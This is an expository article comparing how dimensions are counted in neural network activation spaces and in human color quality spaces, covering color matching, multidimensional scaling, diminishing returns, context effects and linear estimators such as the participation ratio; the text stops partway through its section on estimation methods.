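# The intrinsic dimension of neural network representations compared with human quality spaces

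## What is a quality space, and what does it mean to count its dimensions?

A quality space orders the qualities of one sense by how alike they are, or by how well a perceiver can tell them apart. Color is the standard example. Orange lies close to red and yellow and far from blue, and pink lies between red and white. With enough comparisons of this kind, every shade gets its own place relative to all the others. Philosophers use quality spaces to describe sensations by their relations, since it is hard to describe any one sensation on its own. Psychologists use them to summarize how people judge stimuli.

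A quality dimension is one independent way the qualities in a quality space can differ. In *Quality space computations for consciousness*, Fleming and Shea list the usual dimensions for color: hue (red versus green or blue), saturation (how far a color is from gray) and brightness, or lightness for surfaces. People can rate two colors as alike in one of these dimensions even when the colors differ in the others.

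Researchers also count dimensions in artificial neural networks. A network that processes images or text represents each input as a list of numbers, often several thousand, and the length of that list is one possible dimension count. Other methods estimate how many independent ways the lists actually vary, and these give much lower figures, often a few tens or less. Comparing such an estimate with the three dimensions of human color may or may not tell us how many quality dimensions the network has. That depends on what each number measures, and the literature uses the word "dimension" for at least four different things.

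### Discrimination and judged similarity

A mathematical space consists of a set of points and the relations between them, such as an order or a distance (Kleiner 2024, *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*). In a quality space, the points are qualities. There is less agreement about where the relations come from.

In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, Rosenthal (2025) derives quality spaces from discrimination. His unit is the just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest stimulus difference that a perceiver reliably detects. Two color patches are one JND apart if a person can tell them apart but couldn't if they were physically any closer. Experimenters count a participant as discriminating two stimuli if the participant reports a difference on a fixed share of trials, sometimes 50% and sometimes more.

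To build the space, one starts from any color, changes the stimulus by the smallest amount the person notices (a just noticeable difference, or JND), records the result as a neighbor, and repeats the process from there. The space has an edge where a further change produces something the person cannot perceive at all. It needs more dimensions if the stimulus can vary in several ways that each yield new JNDs. This procedure first produces a map of stimuli. Rosenthal then extrapolates to the qualities themselves, because a person could not tell two stimuli apart if both elicited the same quality. On his account, the similarity of two qualities depends on the number of JNDs between their stimuli, and he accepts no other measure of similarity.

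The procedure gives somewhat irregular results. One sample can be just noticeably different from a second without the reverse being true, a point Rosenthal takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, and thresholds vary between people and within one person over time. Rosenthal treats these irregularities as normal for very fine measurement. He also grants that nobody would in practice build a whole space one JND at a time. The practical shortcut is multidimensional scaling (MDS), which turns a table of dissimilarities into a map with as few axes as fit the data well.

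Many later authors start from the table of dissimilarities and treat it as what needs explaining. Fleming and Shea define a quality space as a subjective similarity space. They list several ways to fill in the table: people rate pairs of stimuli, pick the odd one out of three, or arrange stimuli so that similar ones lie together. N stimuli give an N × N table, and researchers infer the space from it using MDS or a related method. Rosenthal objects that such judgments rest on introspection. He cites experiments in which people matched colors more slowly and less accurately when told to go by how the colors looked to them than when told to match the surfaces themselves. He adds that orange is clearly more like red than like green, but that some comparisons have no clear answer, such as whether red is more like turquoise or forest green.

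The division between those who rely on judged similarity and those who rely on discrimination is less sharp than Rosenthal's classification suggests. He places Austen Clark, who pioneered the quality-space approach with him, in the first group. But *sensory qualities review* (2017), a review of Clark's book *Sensory Qualities*, describes Clark's aim as deriving quality spaces from discrimination data, with one dimension for each distinct qualitative attribute of a sense.

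Besides his account of qualities, Rosenthal has a theory of consciousness, on which a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it. Berger and Brown stress in *Rosenthal's Representationalism* that the two theories are independent, so a state can have a location in a quality space without being conscious.

### The space of a network's activations

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights learned in training, adds the results, usually applies a simple function to the sum, and outputs one number. A layer's activations for a given input are the list of numbers its units output. The layer's width is the number of units it has.

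Three numbers can specify a point in ordinary space, and 4,096 numbers can specify a point in a space with 4,096 axes, one per unit. Distances and angles in that space follow the same formulas as in three dimensions, even though nobody can picture it. Neuroscientists treat brain recordings the same way. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, describe the firing rates of N neurons as one point in an N-dimensional space, and they note that N by itself does not reflect how the activity is organized.

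Current models have widths in the thousands. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied colors in three models that take images and text as input. The lists of numbers they analyzed had 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-VL, 4,096 in InternVL2.5 and 3,840 in Gemma 3.

A layer's activations for a set of related images tend to lie on or near a curved surface within this space rather than filling it. Researchers call this surface the representation manifold, and it can have any number of dimensions. A curve is a one-dimensional manifold, and the skin of a ball is a two-dimensional one. The manifold depends on the inputs, so photographs of dogs and plain color patches will produce different manifolds in the same layer. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language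 Models*, summarize their own observations and earlier work by saying that representations tend to lie on low-dimensional manifolds, which curve so that they occupy more dimensions than they have themselves. A single number therefore cannot describe both a manifold's own dimension and the number of dimensions it occupies.

### Four ways to count

The classic count for human color is the matching dimension, the smallest number of adjustable primary lights with which an observer can match any light. The observer adjusts a mixture of primaries until it looks the same as a test light beside it. (For some test lights, a match requires adding one primary to the test side, which amounts to using a negative quantity of it.) A person with normal color vision needs three primaries. *The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control* explains that daylight vision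 depends on three classes of cone cell in the retina, and a match must excite each class as much as the test light does. That gives three equations, which two adjustable lights cannot in general satisfy. Some 2.4% of people are dichromats, who according to *Orthogonal Relations and Color Constancy in Dichromatic Colorblindness* need only two primaries.

The number three is a fact about the observer. A light can have any amount of power at each wavelength, so the space of possible lights has infinitely many dimensions, as *On the dimensionality of odor space* observes, but the cones reduce each light to three numbers. Jacobs (2018), in *Photopigments and the dimensionality of animal color vision*, takes color matching to define the dimensionality of color vision. In color matching, the observer only reports "same" or "different", so the resulting dimension does not show whether red is closer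 to orange than to green.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move locally while staying on the manifold. It is also the smallest number of continuous variables needed to specify a position on it. A mountain road has intrinsic dimension 1, because the distance from its start is enough to specify a position. The dimension does not depend on how the road climbs and turns, where the variance lies, or whether two distant stretches pass close to each other.

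Embedding dimension is the number of straight axes needed to place all points so that their Euclidean (straight-line) distances match the given dissimilarities. *How can classical multidimensional scaling go wrong?* (2021) defines the dimension of a distance table this way, and *A Remark on the Manhattan Distance Matrix of a Rectangular Grid* (2012) calls the same quantity "embedding dimension". If the points already lie in some space, as activations do, their embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains them. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) uses this second definition, and reports the gap between embedding dimension and intrinsic dimension as a rough measure of how far the manifold is from being flat.

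The simplest form of MDS uses the squared distances to compute the inner product of each pair of points' positions relative to a common origin. The eigenvalues of the resulting table measure how far the points spread along perpendicular axes. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2015) explains that if the distances come from points in d dimensions, all the eigenvalues beyond the first d are zero, so one can find the number of dimensions by counting the nonzero eigenvalues. Human ratings are noisy, which makes the surplus eigenvalues small rather than zero, so researchers have to decide which ones to keep.

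Effective linear dimension builds that decision into the count. It measures how many straight axes the variance spreads over, using the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of units varies together. One version counts the axes needed to hold a fixed share of the variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic give 80% as a common threshold. Another, the participation ratio, divides the square of the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares. It equals k when k axes hold equal shares of the variance and the rest hold none, and it can be fractional.

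Jazayeri and Ostojic use "embedding dimensionality" to mean the threshold count, which is an effective linear dimension and differs from the embedding dimension. An axis that holds 1% of the variance adds one to the embedding dimension but is not included in the threshold count.

### Hues on a circle

Suppose a layer of width 4,096 responds to n hues of equal saturation and lightness, and that the activations lie evenly spaced on a perfect circle. Give the hue numbered k the angle θₖ = 2πk/n. Its activations are then

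$$x_k = c + r\,(\cos\theta_k\,u + \sin\theta_k\,v)$$

where c is the center of the circle, r is its radius, and u and v are two perpendicular directions of length one. Each of c, u and v is a list of 4,096 numbers. All 4,096 units may respond to hue, since u and v can have non-zero entries everywhere, and no inspection of single units would reveal that the points lie in a plane.

The intrinsic dimension of the hue circle is 1, because the angle alone specifies a hue's position, and from any hue one can move only forward or backward along the circle.

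The embedding dimension is 2. Two axes are enough because every point lies in the flat plane that u and v span. One axis is too few. Suppose four hues, called red, yellow, green and blue, sit a quarter turn apart. Neighbors are √2·r, or about 1.41r, apart, and red and green are 2r apart. On a single line, yellow would have to sit midway between red and green, since it is equally far from both, but that would put red and green 2.83r apart instead of 2r. Only comparisons across the circle reveal the second axis, so someone who compared only adjacent hues would have no evidence for it.

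The effective linear dimension is also 2. The variance is r²/2 along both u and v, and the remaining 4,094 eigenvalues are zero, so the participation ratio is (r²)² / (2·(r²/2)²) = 2. The 80% threshold also gives 2, since each axis holds half of the variance.

The figures 1, 2, 2 and 4,096 are all correct for the same points. The first is the number of variables needed to name a hue, the second is the number of straight axes needed to reproduce the distances, the third describes how the variance is divided among axes, and the last is the number of units the network was designed to have. The matching dimension cannot be derived from the circle. Measuring it requires a matching experiment with lights that vary in every way, and the hues in this example do not vary in saturation or lightness.

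The agreement between embedding dimension and effective linear dimension is a special feature of a perfect circle. Small changes to the shape pull the counts apart:

| Shape of the points | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension | Effective linear dimension (participation ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect circle | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ellipse three times as long as it is wide | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Circle with an added ripple along two further axes, one third the size of the circle | 1 | 4 | 2.4 |
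| Flat rectangle ten times as long as it is wide, evenly filled | 2 | 2 | 1.02 |

In the ellipse, 90% of the variance lies along the long axis, so the participation ratio is just above 1, although the points don't lie on a straight line. The rippled loop adds (r/3)·cos 2θ and (r/3)·sin 2θ along two new axes. Its four eigenvalues are in the ratio 9 : 9 : 1 : 1, so its participation ratio is 400/164, or about 2.4. For the rectangle, by contrast, the effective linear dimension is lower than the intrinsic one. Colors that varied a lot in lightness and only slightly in saturation could produce the same pattern, and the low participation ratio would not mean that saturation was missing.

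Measured loops tend to look like the rippled case. Savietto and colleagues found that 100 hues formed a continuous one-dimensional loop in the models they studied, but the loop was warped, with the greens bunched together. Modell and colleagues gave a commercial text model short prompts containing English color names. The model turned each prompt into a point described by 3,072 numbers, and the points fell roughly on a loop in the order of the color wheel, again with visible stretching and bending. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a study with a similar result in mouse brains. The activity of neurons that track which way a mouse is facing formed a ring of intrinsic dimension 1, but the ring was twisted like an elastic band, so it took many more straight axes to capture.

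A plausible reason for the bending is that it makes more functions of hue easy for the next layer to use. That layer starts from weighted sums of the activations, so a quantity is easy to use if some weighted sum already gives it. On a flat circle, every weighted sum has one peak and one trough around the hues, so none can be high for both red and green and low for both yellow and blue. The rippled loop allows such a sum because cos 2θ has two peaks. Modell and colleagues argue more generally that if weighted sums are to yield every polynomial of order p in a single variable, the curve that represents the variable has to wind through a subspace of p + 2 dimensions. Extra embedding dimensions can therefore reflect what a network computes from hue, even though hue itself is still a single variable.

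The figure also depends on which dissimilarities one starts from. The calculation above used straight-line distances between activations. Suppose one instead counts JNDs along the hue loop and finds 25 in each quarter turn. Yellow is then 25 from both red and green, which are 50 from each other, so yellow must lie at the midpoint of a straight line between them. Blue must lie at the same midpoint for the same reason, but yellow and blue are supposed to be 50 apart. No number of straight axes can reproduce these distances, so MDS can only approximate them. Strictly speaking, the distances have no embedding dimension, although the intrinsic dimension of the loop is still 1.

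### Like with like

The two ways of building a human quality space therefore naturally measure different kinds of dimension. Counting the independent directions in which one can step outward by JNDs is a local procedure that gives something close to an intrinsic dimension. Running MDS on a table of judged similarities gives an embedding dimension, or an approximation to one. Color matching gives neither. All three procedures might give three for human color, but the definitions don't guarantee that result, so it would be a finding about color. A set of colors that takes three numbers to specify could still need four or more straight axes to reproduce how alike people find them.

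A comparison between a person and a network therefore has to count dimensions the same way for both. A network's hue loop has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because the experimenter held saturation and lightness fixed, so comparing it with a person's matching dimension of 3 would wrongly suggest that the network lacks two dimensions of color. According to *The Demands of Geometry on Color Vision*, people asked to arrange equally bright surfaces of many hues so that neighbors differ as little as possible also put them in a closed loop. The intrinsic dimension over those stimuli is 1 for both the person and the network.

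The opposite error comes from using too rich a set of stimuli for the network. Suppose a layer's activations for ordinary photographs have an intrinsic dimension of 30. Photographs differ in shape, texture, size, position and many other ways that the three dimensions of human color don't cover. Rosenthal gives visible size, shape and location their own quality spaces, separate from that of color. Fleming and Shea likewise suggest that color and size may not share a space, since people may not experience any similarity between one thing's color and another thing's size. The human figure to compare with 30 would have to come from people's responses to the same photographs, and there is no reason to expect it to be three.

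A fair comparison for color would use the same uniform patches for people and the network, varied in hue, saturation and lightness over the same range. It would then apply multidimensional scaling to people's dissimilarity judgments and to the distances between the network's activations, with the same rule for how many axes to keep.

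## Is human color space three-dimensional?

Color is considered three-dimensional because of color-matching experiments, where that number is well established. Experiments on how similar colors look have produced estimates from two to seven dimensions, and some vision scientists argue that colors in context need six. Most of these results are compatible because the experiments varied different stimuli and counted different things.

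### Matching lights

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed around 1860 that three primaries are enough for a person with normal color vision to match any color. The choice of primaries hardly matters, as long as no mixture of two matches the third (Ennis and Zaidi, 2019, *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*).

A light's spectrum gives its power at every wavelength. Sampling it every 10 nanometers over the visible range, from about 400 to 700 nanometers, yields 31 numbers, which the cones reduce to three.

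The cone classes, called L, M and S, respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Each class adds up the light that reaches it, giving more weight to the wavelengths it is more sensitive to. If P(λ) is the light's power at wavelength λ, and l, m and s are the three sensitivity curves, the cone values are

$$L=\int P(\lambda)\,l(\lambda)\,d\lambda,\qquad M=\int P(\lambda)\,m(\lambda)\,d\lambda,\qquad S=\int P(\lambda)\,s(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

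Two lights seen side by side match when all three values agree. Suppose the first primary at full strength produces the values L₁, M₁ and S₁, and the other two primaries produce values numbered 2 and 3. To match a test light, the observer needs strengths a, b and c such that

$$aL_1+bL_2+cL_3=L,\qquad aM_1+bM_2+cM_3=M,\qquad aS_1+bS_2+cS_3=S$$

These three equations have three unknowns, and they have exactly one solution if the primaries meet Ennis and Zaidi's condition.

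The mathematician Hermann Grassmann stated the rule behind this algebra at about the same time as Maxwell's work. If two mixtures each match a light, then the two mixtures combined match the two lights combined. In the 2022 commentary *Proximity matters*, Brainard traces both this rule and the number three to the cones. The rule holds because adding two spectra adds their cone values, as the formulas above show. Maxwell and Grassmann worked from matches alone, long before anyone could record from a cone.

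When a spectrum is described by 31 numbers, it can change in 28 independent ways without changing L, M or S, and so without any visible effect, provided no wavelength ends up with negative power. Spectra with the same cone values therefore form a class whose members look alike. Koenderink, van Doorn and Gegenfurtner (2020), in *Colors and Things*, define a color as such a class. The space of these classes has three dimensions for over 95% of people.

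Matches don't determine how different two classes look, because they don't fix the relative scales of L, M and S. Suppose one change to a grey light raises its L value by one unit and another raises its S value by one unit. The two changes have equal length if L and S are plotted on the same scale. Multiplying every S value by ten makes the second change ten times as long but leaves every match the same, so matching experiments give no reason to prefer either scale. *Categorical colour geometry* explains that vector spaces in general allow comparisons of size between parallel differences but not between arbitrary ones. Even for parallel differences, the comparison is between amounts of light, and adding twice as much red light needn't look like twice as big a change.

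The matching dimension varies between people. Dichromats need only two primaries because they lack one class of cone. Maxwell used the lights that dichromats confuse to work out the sensitivities of the three cone classes, and Ennis and Zaidi report that recordings from human cones later confirmed such estimates.

A few women may need four primaries. Women who carry a gene for an altered L or M pigment can have four classes of cone, but the fourth adds a dimension only if the brain keeps its signal separate from the others. Gabriele Jordan and colleagues reported in 2010 that only one of 24 carriers of a mild form of red-green deficiency behaved as a tetrachromat on all their tests.

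### Judging similarity

To measure how different two colors look, researchers have to ask people to compare colors that don't match. The usual method is multidimensional scaling (MDS), and its best-known results are consistent with three dimensions. *Color Constancy, Illumination, and Matching* (Davies, 2016) describes 19 MDS experiments by the psychologist Tarow Indow that closely reproduced the Munsell system, a standard collection of color samples ordered by hue, lightness and chroma (which is related to saturation). Indow showed all his samples under neutral, even light.

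A narrower set of colors can give fewer dimensions. In 1954, Gösta Ekman published similarity ratings by 31 people for pairs drawn from 14 lights of different hues. Ekman's factor analysis produced five factors, but when Roger Shepard later applied a form of MDS to the same ratings, the hues fell around a rough circle in two dimensions. The lights differed essentially only in hue, as in the hue loop of the previous section.

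In *Three are Not Enough*, Chang and Carroll (1980) arrived at seven dimensions, give or take one. They chose 26 Munsell chips that varied in hue, saturation and lightness, and mounted all 325 pairs on grey boards. Forty-five people, some with normal color vision and others with one of four kinds of color deficiency, rated each pair from 0 (identical) to 9 (maximally dissimilar). Chang and Carroll analyzed the ratings with INDSCAL, a version of MDS that fits one map to everybody but stretches or shrinks its axes for each person.

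The three-axis map had the usual lightness, red-green and yellow-blue axes. The seven-axis map also had a second version of each, which Chang and Carroll call "folded". The folded lightness axis had very light and very dark colors at one end and medium colors at the other. The folded red-green axis separated red and green from blue, yellow and the greys, and the folded yellow-blue axis separated blue and yellow from red, green and the greys.

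A folded axis behaves roughly like the square of an ordinary one. Let x be a chip's position on the red-green axis, positive for red and negative for green. Then x² is large for red and green, and close to zero for blue, yellow and grey. Because x determines x², the folded axis helps to reproduce the ratings without adding an independent way for chips to differ. The three ordinary axes and their squares make six axes, but three numbers still fix a chip's position on all of them.

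Chang and Carroll suspected that the seventh axis, which separated brilliant yellows and oranges from everything else, was an artifact. Even if it was real, a chip's hue, saturation and lightness would determine its position on the axis. Because the experimenters varied only those three properties, the ratings could show extra bends in a three-dimensional set of colors, but not a fourth independent way for colors to vary.

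The mix of observers may also have contributed to the extra axes. One shared map had to fit both people who confuse reds with greens and people who don't, and stretching its axes may not be enough to reconcile them. Chang and Carroll speculated that some of the extra axes came from the unusual cones of their color-deficient observers. An analysis of the normal observers alone might have needed fewer axes.

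### Diminishing returns

Another reason to expect folded axes, even among people with normal color vision, is that large color differences seem to look smaller than the sum of the small differences that make them up. Color scientists call this effect diminishing returns.

Bujack, Teti and colleagues (2022), in *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space*, tested whether small perceived differences between greys add up to large ones. In each trial, people saw a reference grey and two comparison greys, and chose which comparison was more similar to the reference. Some comparisons were close to the reference and others were far from it. The researchers fitted two models to the choices, both of which placed the greys on a line. The first took the perceived difference between two greys to be the distance between them, so that differences along the line add up. The second passed each distance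 through a curved function before predicting the choice. According to Brainard, the second model predicted choices substantially better, and its function flattened out as distances grew.

This result conflicts with the assumption, which goes back to Riemann and Helmholtz, that color space is Riemannian. In a Riemannian space, even a curved one, the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them. So if B lies on the shortest path from A to C, the distance from A to C equals the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. With diminishing returns, the perceived difference between A and C is smaller than that sum.

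Brainard raises two doubts about the experiment. Bujack and colleagues assumed that the shortest path between two greys runs through other greys, which is plausible, but they didn't establish it. They also collected their data online and pooled it across people, and pooled choices could in principle break the rule even if each person's choices obeyed it.

*Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, a follow-up by Stark, Turton and Bujack, answers some of this. It cites an in-person study that found the same effect for greys, so the online setting probably did not cause it. The new experiment used two lines through color space at constant lightness, one from green to pink and one from blue to orange. The researchers chose these lines because color-difference formulas and experiments on constant hue both indicated that they were probably shortest paths. The 755 participants judged which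 of two outer colors differed more from the middle color.

Their accuracy fell as the two differences grew, as diminishing returns predicts, because two large differences look more alike than two small ones with the same gap between them. A flattening function again improved the predictions on both lines, but the function fitted to one line did worse on the other, so a single correction doesn't work for all of color space. The study still pooled its participants' data, so it doesn't resolve Brainard's second doubt.

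### Three greys and two axes

A small example shows how diminishing returns adds axes to an MDS map. Suppose people judge greys A and B to be 1 apart, B and C to be 1 apart, and A and C to be 1.6 apart. (The numbers are invented.) If the greys lay on a straight line with B in the middle, A and C would be 2 apart, so B has to leave the line. Put A at 0 and C at 1.6 on a horizontal axis. B is equally far from both, so it sits above 0.8, and Pythagoras's theorem gives its height:

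$$\sqrt{1^2-0.8^2}=0.6$$

The greys differ only in lightness, so one number is enough to identify each one. But they form a triangle, which needs two straight axes, so the set has an embedding dimension of 2.

On the vertical axis, the lightest and darkest greys are both at 0 and the medium grey is at 0.6. Chang and Carroll's folded lightness axis has the same arrangement, so diminishing returns alone could have produced it, though their ratings don't prove that this happened.

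More greys can require more axes. If a grey D is one step beyond C, at a distance of 1 from C and 1.6 from B, a flat map can only place it about 1.56 or 2.47 from A. If people judge the difference between A and D to be 2.1, the map needs a third axis. In an extreme case, where perceived difference grows with the square root of the number of steps, every step has to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and 20 greys would need 19 axes. The embedding dimension can therefore grow with the number of samples even though the samples still vary in only one way.

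A model by the Russian psychologists Chingis Izmailov and Evgeny Sokolov accounts for the bending more simply. They applied MDS to estimates of large color differences and got four straight axes, with the colors lying on the surface of a sphere in the four-dimensional space. That surface is three-dimensional, so three angles specify a point on it. In the model, these angles correspond to hue, saturation and brightness. A reanalysis of earlier judgments of Munsell colors gave the same result.

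In the spherical model, colors lie on the surface of a ball, and the perceived difference between two colors is the straight-line distance through it. If the ball has radius R and the colors are d apart along the surface, that distance is 2R·sin(d/2R). It nearly equals d when the colors are close together and falls further below d as they move apart, so the model implies diminishing returns. The surface has an intrinsic dimension of 3 and an embedding dimension of 4. Stark and colleagues' results count against the exact formula, because on a perfect sphere the same curve would relate d to perceived difference everywhere.

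White can also add a dimension to the map. In *Processing bimodal stimuli*, people compared colored bars of equal luminance, which should fit in a plane with red-green and blue-yellow axes. They judged white to be more different from all the other colors than the plane allowed, so MDS needed a third axis. For example, if the hues lay on a circle of radius 1 and white were 1.25 from each of them, white would have to be 0.75 above the center of the circle.

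The number of axes also depends on how literally one takes the judgments. Standard MDS treats 1.6 as a distance to reproduce. Nonmetric MDS, which Brainard recommends as one available tool, uses only the order of the dissimilarities. For the three greys, it only has to place A and C farther apart than either neighboring pair, which a single line can do. The better of Bujack and colleagues' two models also kept the greys on a line and added a curved function. Two straight axes describe the three judgments as well as one axis with a curved function does.

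Ennis and Zaidi found that the geometry changes with what people take similarity to mean, which is a more basic problem. They gave four observers pairs of colors and asked them to set a third color to the midpoint of each pair. Each observer started with four colors as the corners of a quadrilateral, found the midpoints of its sides, and then found the midpoint between each pair of opposite side-midpoints. If colors add like vectors, the two final settings must be the same color, since both are the average of the four corners. This is true in Euclidean space, so a mismatch would rule out the Euclidean maps that MDS usually produces.

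When Ennis and Zaidi's instructions mentioned only similarity, the two settings were far apart in all but one case. When they told the same observers to find the color halfway between the endpoints in both redness-greenness and blueness-yellowness, the settings agreed. The study had very few observers, but the contrast was clear, and it means that an MDS result depends partly on the instructions.

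Because of diminishing returns, the two ways of building a quality space also produce different spaces. Rosenthal measures similarity only in JNDs, so if A, B and C are evenly spaced in JNDs, A is twice as far from C as from B, and the greys lie on a straight line. In a space built from judged similarity, they would form a different shape. Rosenthal could treat the mismatch as one more reason to distrust such judgments, whereas someone who starts from judgments would conclude that JNDs don't add up to similarity. Stark and colleagues measured their steps with an industrial color-difference formula instead of counting JNDs, so their data don't test Rosenthal's measure directly.

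### Colors in context

The experiments described so far showed patches against constant surroundings under constant light. When the surroundings change, a patch can look different even though the light from it stays the same. Most models allow for this without adding any dimensions. *The peculiar nature of simultaneous colour contrast in uniform surrounds* (Ekroll, Faul and Niederée, 2004) describes the usual assumption that the visual system combines three cone values from the patch and three from the surround into a code of three numbers. Under this assumption, a new surround moves the patch's color within the same three-dimensional space, and an observer should be able to restore the original color by adjusting the patch.

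Ekroll and colleagues found cases where that is impossible. Observers saw one patch on a neutral surround and adjusted another on a blue surround until the two looked as alike as possible. If the first patch was a paler blue than the blue surround, no setting gave a true match. Whenever the adjustable patch was less blue than its surround, it seemed to split into a yellowish color and the blue of the background, much as if one color were visible through the other. In many of their best settings, observers just copied the color of the surround.

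Greys give a simpler version of the problem. In *Brightness and Darkness as Perceptual Dimensions* (2007), Vladusich, Lucassen and Cornelissen showed six observers a grey ring with a black disk inside it and a white background. The disk makes the ring look brighter, and the background makes it look darker. The observers adjusted a second ring, with a less extreme disk and background, to look like the first, and then rated from 1 to 10 how possible a perfect match was. The ratings fell as the contrast between the two displays grew.

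Vladusich and colleagues propose that brightness and darkness are separate dimensions. Making the second ring lighter raises its contrast with the dark disk and lowers its contrast with the light background, so an observer can match the brightness or the darkness but not both. If greys formed a single dimension from dark to bright, an observer who adjusted the second ring from too dark to too bright would have to pass through a match.

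In a second experiment, the same number of people rated the similarity of two rings shown one after the other, sometimes with the light and dark regions swapped. The two-dimensional model, with settings taken from the first experiment, predicted the overall pattern, but it also predicted near-perfect matches in some cases where people still saw a difference. Vladusich and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a simplification in the model or to another dimension.

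They also suggest that redness, greenness, blueness and yellowness are separate dimensions, which would give human color six. *Perceiving Opponent Hues in Color Induction Displays* (2011) reports that people can see colors that are both red and green in normal viewing, which should be impossible if red and green are opposite ends of one axis, as the standard picture holds. Earlier work had found such colors only when a device held the image still on the retina.

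Niederée's *More than three dimensions* (2010) gives a more general argument from continuity. According to Mausfeld's summary in *Colour within an internalist framework*, it concludes that even for a patch in a plain surround, the color code must have more than three dimensions if one accepts topological assumptions that almost all models make. Mausfeld also relies on an experiment by Ekroll, Faul and colleagues, reported in *The natural center of chromaticity space is not always achromatic* (2002). In a three-dimensional model, all the lines of constant hue should meet at the point where a patch looks colorless. The experiment found that they can meet at a different point.

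Color judgments also need more dimensions when the lighting varies. Davies describes multidimensional scaling experiments in which Tokunaga and Logvinenko showed people pairs of colored papers under different lights and asked how dissimilar the papers were. They needed at least six dimensions to represent the judgments. They also report that three may be enough under uniform light.

These results are all consistent with trichromacy. A patch and its surround together supply six cone values, three each. The color of a sheet of paper and the color of the light on it also supply six if an observer can tell them apart. Researchers disagree about how many of the six values are preserved in what people see, and whether any beyond three are part of the patch's color.

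We often see a white wall as white and also see that the light on it is yellowish. Davies suggests that people experience both a material color and a lighting color, each with its own three dimensions of hue, saturation and lightness. He applies this to experiments by Arend and Reeves, who asked people to match patches under different simulated lights. On a scale where 1 means that the change of light had no effect on the match, people averaged 0.2 when told to match hue and saturation, and 0.52 when told to make the patches look as if they came from the same piece of paper. People seem to have attended to different aspects of the same displays under the two instructions.

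This reply fits the papers experiment well, and the split colors that Ekroll and colleagues describe also resemble one colored layer in front of another. In a further experiment, they varied the colors within the surround while keeping its average color the same. Of the surround's two effects, the one they link to split colors disappeared. Plain surrounds may therefore be a special case that tells us little about patches in a varied scene.

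The reply applies less well to the grey rings. Vladusich and colleagues point out that their displays were flat images on a screen, that they told participants to match the shades of grey they saw, and that swapping a ring's light and dark borders doesn't suggest any particular change in lighting.

Even when lighting is involved, it's unclear whether there are two three-dimensional spaces or one six-dimensional space. If the spaces are separate, a given difference in material color should look equally large under any color of lighting. *Processing bimodal stimuli* reports that color and orientation passed a similar test, because people judged the angles of two bars equally dissimilar whether both bars were blue or both were yellow. Tokunaga and Logvinenko doubt that material and lighting would pass, because they think all six coordinates depend on both the paper being viewed and the light.

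Davies also notes that people asked to compare "papers" may have relied on what they inferred about the papers as well as how they looked. If so, three of the six dimensions could describe appearance and the other three could describe those inferences. He finds this objection somewhat selective, because its supporters accept the three-dimensional maps that the same method produced under uniform light.

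### What remains of the number three

Human color space is three-dimensional when its dimension is measured by color matching, and even Mausfeld exempts the space of matches from his criticism. That number holds for most people but not for dichromats, and perhaps not for the rare tetrachromat.

There is also a good case that human color space has an intrinsic dimension of three when the surroundings, the lighting and the observer's state of adaptation stay fixed. Under these conditions, a uniform patch in daylight affects color vision only through its three cone values, so the qualities it produces can vary in at most three independent ways. Discrimination experiments show that people see changes in all three. In *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026) had eight observers start from each of 35 colors and move away from it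 in 14 directions until the color looked clearly different. Each starting color had a small, roughly ellipsoidal region around it within which colors looked much the same.

*Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* (Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2026) measured finer differences among colors of equal luminance, with over 12,000 trials for each of eight people. The thresholds formed approximate ellipses, smallest near grey, as expected if fixing luminance leaves two dimensions. Both studies measured local regions of color space, so they support the count of independent directions but don't establish how far apart distant colors look.

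Hue, saturation and lightness can also be defined without a Riemannian geometry. In *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space*, Bujack, Stark and colleagues (2025) define all three using only perceived similarity, in a space that allows diminishing returns. They define the line of greys as the colors closest to black at each level of lightness, which works only in such a space.

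Three is an approximate embedding dimension for human color space. Three axes reproduce the broad layout of similarity judgments about patches under uniform light, as in Indow's experiments, but a closer fit may need four, seven or more, depending on the samples, the observers and the form of MDS. When surroundings or lighting vary, colors probably differ in more than three independent ways, unless we attribute some of the variation to a separate quality such as the color of the light.

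## How is the intrinsic dimension of a network's activations estimated?

To estimate the intrinsic dimension of a layer's activations, researchers run a few thousand inputs through the network and treat the layer's activations for each input as a point in activation space. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes separate activations at each token, so researchers have to choose which activations to keep. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied 28 language models and kept only the activations at the last token, because the model computes its answer from them.

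The simplest methods give an effective linear dimension. The usual estimators of intrinsic dimension use only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbors.

### Linear counts

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight axis along which the points vary most, then the axis at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these axes are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix. The estimated dimension is the number of axes needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance. If a layer has eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the rest are zero, the first axis holds 50% of the variance, the first two hold 75% and the first three hold 87.5%. A threshold of 70% gives two dimensions, 80% gives three and 90% gives four, and nothing in the data determines which threshold to use.

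The participation ratio needs no threshold:

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{(4+2+1+1)^2}{16+4+1+1}=\frac{64}{22}\approx 2.9$$

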